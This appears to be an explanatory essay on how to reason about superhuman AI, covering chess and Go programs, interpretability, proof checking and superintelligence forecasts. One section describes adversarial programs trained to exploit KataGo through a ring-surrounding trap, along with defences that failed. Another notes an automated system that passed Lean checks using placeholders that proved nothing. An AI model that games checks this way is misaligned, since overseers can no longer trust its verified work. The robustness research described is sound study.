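Allie uses a specialised search that slightly improves its predictions, so looking ahead doesn't always make a model less like a person. Nobody knows how high the match rate could go, since the same player may choose different moves in the same position on different days.

Ordinary players are harder to predict than experts. *Matilda* (2026) tested Maia-3 on a different set of games and found that its predictions matched 52.1% of moves by players rated 900 to 1200, and 61.2% of moves by those rated 2500 to 2800. This is probably because strong players agree more often about the best move, while weak players make many different mistakes. The variety of mistakes may also explain why the Maia network trained on players rated around 1100 reached a rating of 1487 when it played online. It always chose the move to which it gave the highest probability, so, like the average learning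 curve, it didn't represent any individual. The most popular move among weak players is probably better than the move a typical weak player makes.

Monroe and colleagues also used the design of Maia-3 to improve Leela, adding more than 100 rating points to one of the strongest engines in the world. The two networks have similar structures, but Maia-3 was trained on games between people and Leela's network on games the engine had played against itself. A theory of how such networks learn might therefore cover both a network that imitates an average player and a superhuman one. But neither network is an explanation of chess, and someone who fully understood Leela still wouldn't know why players rated 1100 make the mistakes they do.

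### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. It is therefore a more independent example than a language model trained on human writing. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could still work out many human chess concepts from the numbers inside its network. People and AlphaZero seem to have arrived at some of the same ideas separately, perhaps because those ideas help in playing chess well.

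Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked in AlphaZero for ideas that people did not already have. AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a list of numbers. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives the position's score for that concept.

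To find the weights, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected. They looked for weights that gave the positions in the preferred sequence higher scores throughout (or lower scores, if the plan was to avoid something), using as few non-zero weights as possible. They used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, because they wanted ideas it had learned late in training.

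This produced many candidates, but only about 17 of every 1,000 passed two tests. The first was whether another network could learn the concept. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. The second test was whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce the concept's weights more accurately than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

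Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, then tried to learn some of the concepts. Each attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
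| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour took an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakened the defence of Black's king. In one continuation, White could then give up the queen for two less valuable pieces and still have the better position. Without the pawn's advance, the same sacrifice would have lost.

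The results are encouraging but weak. The grandmasters improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The reported standard error of 0.12 seems too small, because that mix of gains and losses implies at least 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation. The study also had no comparison group, so the grandmasters might have improved as much after studying other difficult puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the solutions may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, and they call the study a proof of concept.

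The preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes one failure with a concept that involved gaining space on the board instead of winning back lost pieces. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but rejected the right move in a later one because he thought Black could keep the extra material. In other cases, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

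Even the successes don't provide an explanatory theory. The grandmasters learned from examples without being told what the examples had in common. Schut and colleagues can explain individual moves, such as the bishop's detour, but they admit that they can describe the concept behind them only roughly. The study therefore suggests that people can acquire some superhuman skill without anyone being able to state it. It provides little evidence about the concepts that the first test removed, which may include the ones people would find hardest.

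### A superhuman program that amateurs can beat

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest program whose code is public, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it's too late to save it.

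*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that an attacker, a program trained to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo. But the attacker wasn't good at Go in general, and amateurs could beat it. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned its strategy and used it to defeat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Strength at Go therefore doesn't always form a simple ranking, because KataGo beats professionals, the attacker beats KataGo, and amateurs beat the attacker.

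Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. One, which KataGo's developer had already adopted, was to add positions with dangerous rings to its training. The improved version never lost to the original attacker. But the researchers then trained new attackers, one of which won 56% of its games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo took 65,536 steps of search before each move, far more than the 64 at which it is already superhuman. Another attacker exploited a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

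For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. The final version usually beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. A separately trained attacker won 81% at 512 steps, although *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of examples from the project, lists its win rate as only 4% at 4,096 steps. The third defence was a different type of neural network, but a program that used it lost to the same kind of attack. The network had seemed a plausible cause because many Go programs with the same weakness shared one type, as the project's page *Vision transformer* explains.

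*Beyond the Board*, an account of the research on the Alignment Forum, reports that the defences increased the computing power needed to find new attacks. Still, people can avoid the trap after a short explanation, whereas KataGo kept losing to variations of it after training on many examples. Tseng and colleagues suspect, but haven't proved, that the cause is self-play, since a program that practises only against itself rarely meets an opponent that exploits its blind spots.

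A more recent match raised doubts about how far ahead of people KataGo is even in ordinary play. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. Three games are too few to measure the gap, and Shin wasn't confident he could win consistently with two stones. Before the match he said that beating the program without a head start was currently impossible (International Business Times, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*).

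A program can be superhuman without playing perfectly. KataGo lost 97% of its games against one opponent, which could not happen to a perfect player, so it must be far from perfect in at least some positions. Anyone who treated it as nearly ideal would have wrongly predicted that no amateur could defeat it. Using AIXI, or any other ideal agent, to predict a real machine risks the same kind of error. Vinge's principle also needs to be applied carefully, because an amateur who can't predict KataGo's moves in most positions can still predict its mistake in the trap.

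### Concepts with no human counterpart

A general system might contain ideas much stranger than the bishop's detour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes looking for distinctions that a language model uses but for which humans have no adequate concept, called *xeno-representations*. Most research on the inside of language models starts with a human concept, such as truth or deception, and looks for something in the model that corresponds to it, so it is likely to miss anything for which people have no concept.

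Part of Pierucci and colleagues' argument is mathematical. There are infinitely many possible descriptions in English, but each is a finite string of letters, so they can all go into one numbered list. If the numbers inside a model could vary continuously, its internal states would have too many possible properties for any such list, so some properties would have no description. However, this is a result about an idealised model, since a real computer has only finitely many states. It also doesn't show that a trained model uses any of the properties that people can't describe, which Pierucci and colleagues accept is a question for experiments.

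Researchers could identify a representation in a model without knowing what it means. They could find a pattern of activity, record when it occurs, and change it to see how the model's behaviour changes. That could let them make useful predictions about its behaviour. AlphaZero's chess concepts are close to an example, because researchers were able to locate and teach them but had trouble putting them into words.

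But people can have a concept without having a word for it. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, yet English speakers can also see the difference. A representation that looks alien may become understandable with the right mathematics. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes a small network that learned to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers discovered that it treated the numbers as rotations of a circle and combined them with trigonometry. Nobody had taught it this method, but people who knew the mathematics could recognise it.

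Researchers have some evidence about how much of a language model's activity relates to words. Pierucci and colleagues describe a July 2026 study in which Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal patterns that make particular words more likely to appear later in the model's output. These patterns form what the study calls *J-space*, which occupies only a specific part of the model's activity. Other researchers have trained a system to describe a model's internal state in ordinary language and then reconstruct the state from the description alone. The reconstruction errors indicate how much information the description left out.

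Activity outside J-space may still fit human concepts. People can't report how they recognise a face or keep their balance, but scientists can describe parts of both processes. The J-space findings help researchers decide where to look for a xeno-representation but don't show that one exists.

### Checking a proof without understanding its source

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. Four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured an upper limit on how fast the number of pairs could grow for large numbers of points. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had found arrangements that exceed that limit, using methods from a distant branch of number theory. Park reports that, on the same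 day, nine mathematicians published a companion paper that verified the argument and made it easier to follow.

Those mathematicians didn't need a theory of the model, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Most people would need some time to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,633, but anyone can quickly confirm that 89 × 97 works. Proofs can be checked by a program called a *proof assistant*, such as Lean, which tests whether every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier steps, definitions and axioms. The program is far simpler than the model that wrote the proof, and it checks a superhuman machine's proof the same way it checks a student's.

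When Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can be confident that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, even if nobody knows how an AI model found it. This doesn't help them predict which problems the model will solve next or where it will fail. A checked proof may not even explain why the theorem is true, if it consists of thousands of steps with no visible idea behind them, as in a 549-move chess win.

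People also have to check that the computer verified the right thing. Park describes two attempts to translate the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean. In the first, an automated system filled gaps in the available mathematics with placeholders that Lean accepted but proved nothing. The second succeeded only by assuming two deep theorems that nobody had yet translated. Someone told only that Lean accepted the file could miss both problems.

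This kind of checking requires an exact statement of what counts as a correct answer, which is available in mathematics but rarely elsewhere. Park wants AI systems to state the claims behind important decisions in a form a computer can check, but he acknowledges that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer the wrong question. For example, a machine might prove that a bridge will carry every load in its specification, but the bridge could still collapse if the engineers had underestimated the traffic.

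## What can be inferred about minds above the human level

Any claim about a general superhuman mind has to be inferred from something else. Some researchers start from human psychology and ask what a mind without our limits could do. Others start from an ideal reasoner or the laws of physics, or assume that AI systems will keep improving at their recent rate. How much to trust a claim depends on the theory behind it and whether any observation could prove it wrong.

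### From the limits of human experts

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala asks how much better than people a machine could become at predicting which actions will achieve its goals. He would have preferred to start with a precise theory of how minds acquire abilities, but AI research had not produced one, so he uses studies of human expertise.

The psychologist Gary Klein found that when people imagine how a situation will develop, they usually keep track of about three causes and six steps. He suspected that the limit of three causes comes from working memory, which can hold only a little information at once. For example, one professor used inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate to predict, fairly accurately, how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism. His main mistake was to believe the government's promise to close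 unproductive plants ruthlessly. Sotala suggests that adding the government's caution as a fourth cause might have improved the forecast considerably.

Sotala also draws on the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest with questions such as whether Greece would still be in the EU on a given date. The contest measured accuracy with the Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities given to each possible outcome. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 if it happens. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. At the end of the first year, the best participants, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

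Put together, the inference has four steps:

1. People can include only about three causes in a mental simulation, because working memory is small.
2. People who take somewhat more causes into account predict much better.
3. A machine could take far more causes into account.
4. A machine could therefore predict much better than people, at least in some domains.

The second step is the weakest. Superforecasters differed from other participants in several ways. For example, they chose their probabilities so precisely that rounding them to the nearest 5% made their forecasts less accurate. Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than the others, since some spent only a few hours a day on a large number of questions. He takes this to mean that a few extra factors can help a great deal. But it could equally mean that the number of factors hardly matters, and that superforecasters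 are better at choosing the right ones.

Sotala points out that human working memory is not like a computer's memory, so adding memory chips to a computer simulating a brain would not let the brain think about more things at once. A mind that could consider more causes at once would also need more evidence. Three yes-or-no factors can combine in eight ways, but twenty can combine in more than a million, and far fewer than a million countries have given up socialism.

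Researchers could test the inference by giving one AI forecaster the same evidence many times and varying how many causes it may use. If its accuracy stopped improving beyond four causes, a larger working memory would help little on those questions.

Some events may be unpredictable for any mind. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend the forecast by only about twenty days. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but notes that they depend partly on the forecaster's knowledge. For example, weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before meteorologists had a good theory.

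He is more convincing when he argues that the benefits of intelligence are unlikely to run out exactly at the human level. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, and the brain's need for energy limits how many cells it can have. Neither limit depends on how useful more intelligence would be. Better minds are therefore probably possible, but we can't estimate from this how much better they could be.

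### From a perfect calculation

A bag contains a fair coin and a coin that lands heads three times in four. Someone draws one without looking, tosses it once and gets heads. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, the chance that she has the biased coin is now 0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.5), or 60%. A superhuman mind that saw the same toss would arrive at the same figure. To do better, it would have to toss the coin again or examine it.

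Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, uses this idea against the prediction that a machine could rapidly make itself more intelligent by rewriting its own program. He lists four ways to become better at prediction, each with its own limit:

| Way to improve | Limit |
|---|---|
| Calculate more accurately | Nothing is more accurate than a perfect calculation |
| Calculate faster | The speed of the hardware |
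| Start with better prior beliefs | Reasoning alone can't improve beliefs that come before all evidence |
| Get better data | Depends on the world as well as the mind |

Benthall concludes that a machine would soon need faster hardware and better data, which it can't get by thinking. This is correct for a mind that already reasons almost perfectly, but real minds may be very far from that. With 50 yes-or-no unknowns there are about 10¹⁵ possible combinations, so people and machines have to approximate, and they could go on finding better approximations for a long time. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance at recognising images has fallen by a factor of about three a year. Over ten years that would be a factor of about 59,000, without any improvement in hardware. Human researchers made most of these advances, so they don't show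 that a machine could do the same alone, but they suggest that programs still had a lot of room to improve.

Real minds also don't begin with every hypothesis. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted. Albert Einstein explained the difference in 1915 with a new theory of gravity that fitted decades-old observations. In Benthall's model, Einstein's theory would have been among the hypotheses from the start, and the data would only have raised its probability. A machine that kept making discoveries of this kind from old data, on the same hardware, would show that the limits Benthall describes matter little in practice.

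### Whether intelligence could explode

Benthall also examines an equation from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the growth rate of a machine's intelligence equals the effort that goes into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If a more intelligent machine contributes more effort and the resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. But resistance may rise as the easy improvements run out. Here are three cases in which intelligence starts at 100 on an arbitrary scale, effort is proportional to intelligence, and growth in the first year is about 10:

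| How resistance changes | Intelligence after 50 years |
|---|---|
| Stays constant | 14,841 |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | 1,225 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | 600 |

Nobody knows which case is closest to the truth, and Benthall observes that Bostrom gives no units for any of the three quantities. The equation therefore can't show whether an explosion will happen. Benthall concedes that his argument is not decisive.

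Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) raises a different difficulty by considering digital minds in a simulated world. If their whole world ran faster and faster, people outside would see them think at an enormous rate. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, the inhabitants might notice only that the physical world seemed to be slowing down. An explosion of speed is therefore not the same as an explosion of intelligence. On the Legg-Hutter score, an explosion of intelligence has a ceiling, AIXI, but the score can't be used to work out how close a machine could get to it.

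### What a more intelligent mind would choose

Even an ideal reasoner needs a rule for making decisions. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski, describes three standard rules that can lead to different choices. Consider a farmer who can plant only rice, only millet, or half of each. Her profit, in thousands of dollars, depends on the weather:

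| Plan | Dry year | Wet year | Average | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Millet | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Half of each | 2 | 7 | 4.5 | 2 | 3 |

If she thinks wet and dry years are equally likely and follows the *Bayesian* rule, she plants rice, which has the highest average profit. If she follows the *maximin* rule, she chooses the plan with the best worst result, which is millet. Her *regret* is the difference between her profit and what the best plan for that year would have earned. The *minimax-regret* rule is to minimize the greatest possible regret, so she plants half rice and half millet.

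Dominitz and Manski emphasise that decision theory doesn't rank any of these rules as more intelligent than the others. AIXI follows the Bayesian rule, so it is the best agent only for a theorist who has chosen that rule. Even if we knew that a farmer had superhuman intelligence and knew exactly what information she had about the weather, we couldn't infer what she would plant without knowing which rule she followed.

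It would be safer to predict what she wouldn't plant. If barley earned 3 in any weather, she would always do better with millet, and nearly all theorists agree that a decision maker should reject such an option when she can recognise it. But this prediction is hard to refute, because if she planted barley anyway, an observer could conclude that she liked barley.

The table also includes only two possibilities, a dry year and a wet year. If a flood could destroy the whole crop, all three rules might lead to a bad choice. Dominitz and Manski believe that general intelligence is mainly evident in making a realistic list of what might happen. This means excluding what the evidence rules out without treating guesses as certainties. Decision theory takes the list as given, so it omits what may be the most important part of intelligence.

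The main example is missing data. Suppose that 60% of the people in a survey reply and half of them answer yes, which is 30% of the whole sample. If none of the people who didn't reply would have said yes, the true figure is 30%, and if all of them would have, it is 70%. Asking ten times as many people won't narrow this range if 40% still don't reply. A superhuman mind would face the same range unless it found another kind of data or made an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

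Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine-learning systems will handle this problem better than people do. Researchers could test this prediction by giving a machine many old surveys whose missing answers later became available, and checking whether its ranges were narrower than those of human experts and still contained the truth.

### From the laws of physics and logic

Some limits apply to every mind, whichever decision rule it follows. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds, and it is easy to find something that each rules out:

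| Kind of limit | Something it rules out |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Sending a message faster than light |
| Real time | Learning the ten-year effects of a drug in a week, if no simulation is accurate enough |
| Physical manipulation | Building a city without using time or energy |
| Ignorance | Forecasting the weather years ahead from imprecise measurements |
| Computational complexity | Solving every case of certain problems in a practical amount of time |
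| Logic | Writing a program that can tell whether any given program will halt |

These inferences are the most secure because they rest on well-tested physics and mathematical proof, and they don't require a theory of intelligence. For example, modern physics implies that no machine can send a message faster than light, however intelligent it is. The exception is computational complexity, where some of the most important limits are still conjectures.

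These limits are secure, but they are often very distant. A nerve signal travelling at 100 metres a second crosses a brain 15 centimetres wide in 1.5 milliseconds. Light travels 450 kilometres in that time, so a machine the size of a small country could in principle send signals across itself as quickly as a brain does. Physics also sets a minimum on the energy needed to erase one bit of information. At room temperature, a machine running on 20 watts, about the power of a brain, could erase up to 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Even if each of the brain's hundred trillion connections carried ten signals a second, and each signal counted as a thousand bits, the total would be thousands of times below this limit.

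Genewein and colleagues admit that their list doesn't settle whether a superintelligent machine could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the climate. No law of physics obviously forbids a cure for ageing, but a machine still might not be able to find and test one in a reasonable time. Even with a complete theory of intelligence, scientists would need to know more about ageing to answer the question.

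### From a line on a graph

Most forecasts of AI rely on trends instead. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, records how long skilled people need for a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then estimates the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. This length is the system's *time horizon*. Suppose a system completes 90% of the tasks that take a person 15 minutes, 50% of those that take two hours and 10% of those that take 16 hours. Its time horizon is two hours, even if it finishes a two-hour task in five minutes.

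METR found in 2025 that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but estimates based on more recent systems are closer to four months. Starting from 16 hours, two years of growth would lead to tasks of about 170 hours (a month's work) at the slower rate and about 1,000 hours (six months' work) at the faster one. No theory explains why the horizon should double at a steady rate, so there is no principled way to choose between the two rates.

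METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes time horizons above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. METR could pay people to work on longer tasks, but some tasks have no human working time because nobody can do them. A time horizon can therefore measure a system's ability up to the human level and somewhat beyond it, but not how well the system does things that are impossible for people.

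Epoch AI, a research organisation, avoids this problem by comparing AI systems with one another. Its Capabilities Index assigns each system a number for ability and each test a number for difficulty, chosen to best fit the known scores. This lets researchers compare systems that have never taken the same test. Suppose an old system gets 50% on an easy test, a new system gets 50% on a hard one, and a third system gets 88% on the easy test and 12% on the hard one. In a simple version of the method, a system scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty, 88% when its ability is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower. The third system is then two units above the old one and two units below the new one, so the new system is four units above the old one. The unit is arbitrary, however, and a gain of four units doesn't indicate which new things a system can do.

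Researchers can also extrapolate trends in the resources that go into AI. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computers give 1.5 times as much computing power for the money, companies spend 2.5 times as much on them, and programs become three times as efficient. Together these multiply to about 11 times a year, which their report rounds down to ten, or ten billion times over a decade. But one estimate the report cites is that programs become six times as efficient each year, which would make the total after ten years about a thousand times larger.

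There is also no known rule for how much ability increases with computing power. Genewein and colleagues say that abilities might grow exponentially, or only by equal steps that each require ten times as much computing power as the last. They also expect frictions to turn rapid growth into an S-shaped curve eventually, and the top of such a curve can't be predicted from its early part. For example, if two quantities start at 1, and one keeps doubling while the other levels off at 1,000, they can differ by less than 2% over the first four doublings. After ten doublings, the first is at 1,024 and the second at about 506.

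Their safest forecast is that tasks machines can already do will become much cheaper. If the cost of a given task falls by a factor of four a year, one that costs a billion dollars today will cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. This could change society considerably even if AI systems never became more capable. The forecast would fail only if costs stopped falling so fast.

Forecasts based on trends have the advantage of being easy to refute. If the best systems' time horizons, measured on long enough tasks, stayed the same for two years, the forecast of steady doubling would be wrong. But without a theory, nobody would know whether the cause was a shortage of data, a flaw in the training method or a real limit on minds.

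### Whether there is a scale to extend

A line on a graph also needs a quantity on its vertical axis, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, deny that intelligence can be that quantity. Their definition of general intelligence is close to Legg and Hutter's, but they see no objective way to decide how much each goal and environment should count. Someone could invent a formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another formula, about as plausible, would give a very different number.

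They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, changes too small for a person to see can make a program mislabel a photograph. On their view, such a mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, because people have blind spots too, including optical illusions. A high score on one kind of test doesn't prove that a system has general intelligence either. KataGo's defeats by amateurs show that abilities can be uneven in this way even within a single game.

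For Genewein and colleagues, intelligence is still a continuum, because a weighted average over tasks puts even uneven systems in order. That order can depend on the weights, as it does on the Legg-Hutter score. The question is how often the choice of weights makes a difference, and a small example suggests an answer:

| | Programming | Mathematics | Handling objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 5 | 5 | 5 |
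| System A | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| System B | 8 | 7 | 6 |

If all three tasks count equally, System A averages 6.7 and beats the person. If handling objects counts for two-thirds and the other tasks for one-sixth each, System A averages 4.3 and loses. System B beats the person under any weighting because it is better at all three tasks.

The objection is therefore strong against claims that a machine is human-level overall or twice as intelligent as a person. It is much weaker against defining superintelligence as better performance in virtually every domain, since a machine like System B would score higher on almost any scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that anyone will build such a machine, and expect people to remain better at some things as long as our minds and AI systems have different designs. A machine with no important weaknesses would prove them wrong, but people would still disagree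 about how to weigh the abilities of anything less capable.

Epoch's index provides some evidence about present systems. If its single number for each system can predict results on tests not used to calculate that number, AI abilities have so far risen together. That doesn't require a single underlying ability, any more than the general factor in human test scores does. Developers use more computing power and better training to improve many abilities at once, and they choose which ones to work on, so the pattern could break down if they concentrated on different ones.

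### Why an IQ of 1,000 has no meaning

IQ, the best-known scale of human intelligence, can't measure a mind far above our own because it ranks people against each other. Psychologists give a test to a large sample of people, rank the results, and assign scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 15. A score of 130 means that a person did better than about 98% of people of the same age. By the same calculation, a score of 195 would belong to about one of the roughly eight billion people alive, so a higher score couldn't mean doing better than more people.

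Intelligence has no unit like the metre, which doesn't depend on how people compare with one another. A giraffe and a skyscraper both rank above every human in height, but we can measure the difference between them in metres. A machine slightly better than the best human test-taker and one vastly better would likewise each rank above every human, and if both answered every question correctly, the test couldn't separate them at all.

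Differences in ability continue to matter near the top of the human range, even above the level of an ordinary professor. Sotala cites a long study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people. Among those in the top 1% for ability, 3.8% of the lowest quarter had earned a patent, compared with 7.5% of the highest quarter. In a group selected for ability at the one-in-10,000 level, the figure was 19%. These figures compare people with other people, so they can't be extrapolated to a machine by assigning it a higher score.

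A prediction that a machine will have an IQ of 1,000 therefore can't be tested. A testable prediction would be that a machine will forecast elections a year ahead as accurately as the best people do a month ahead.
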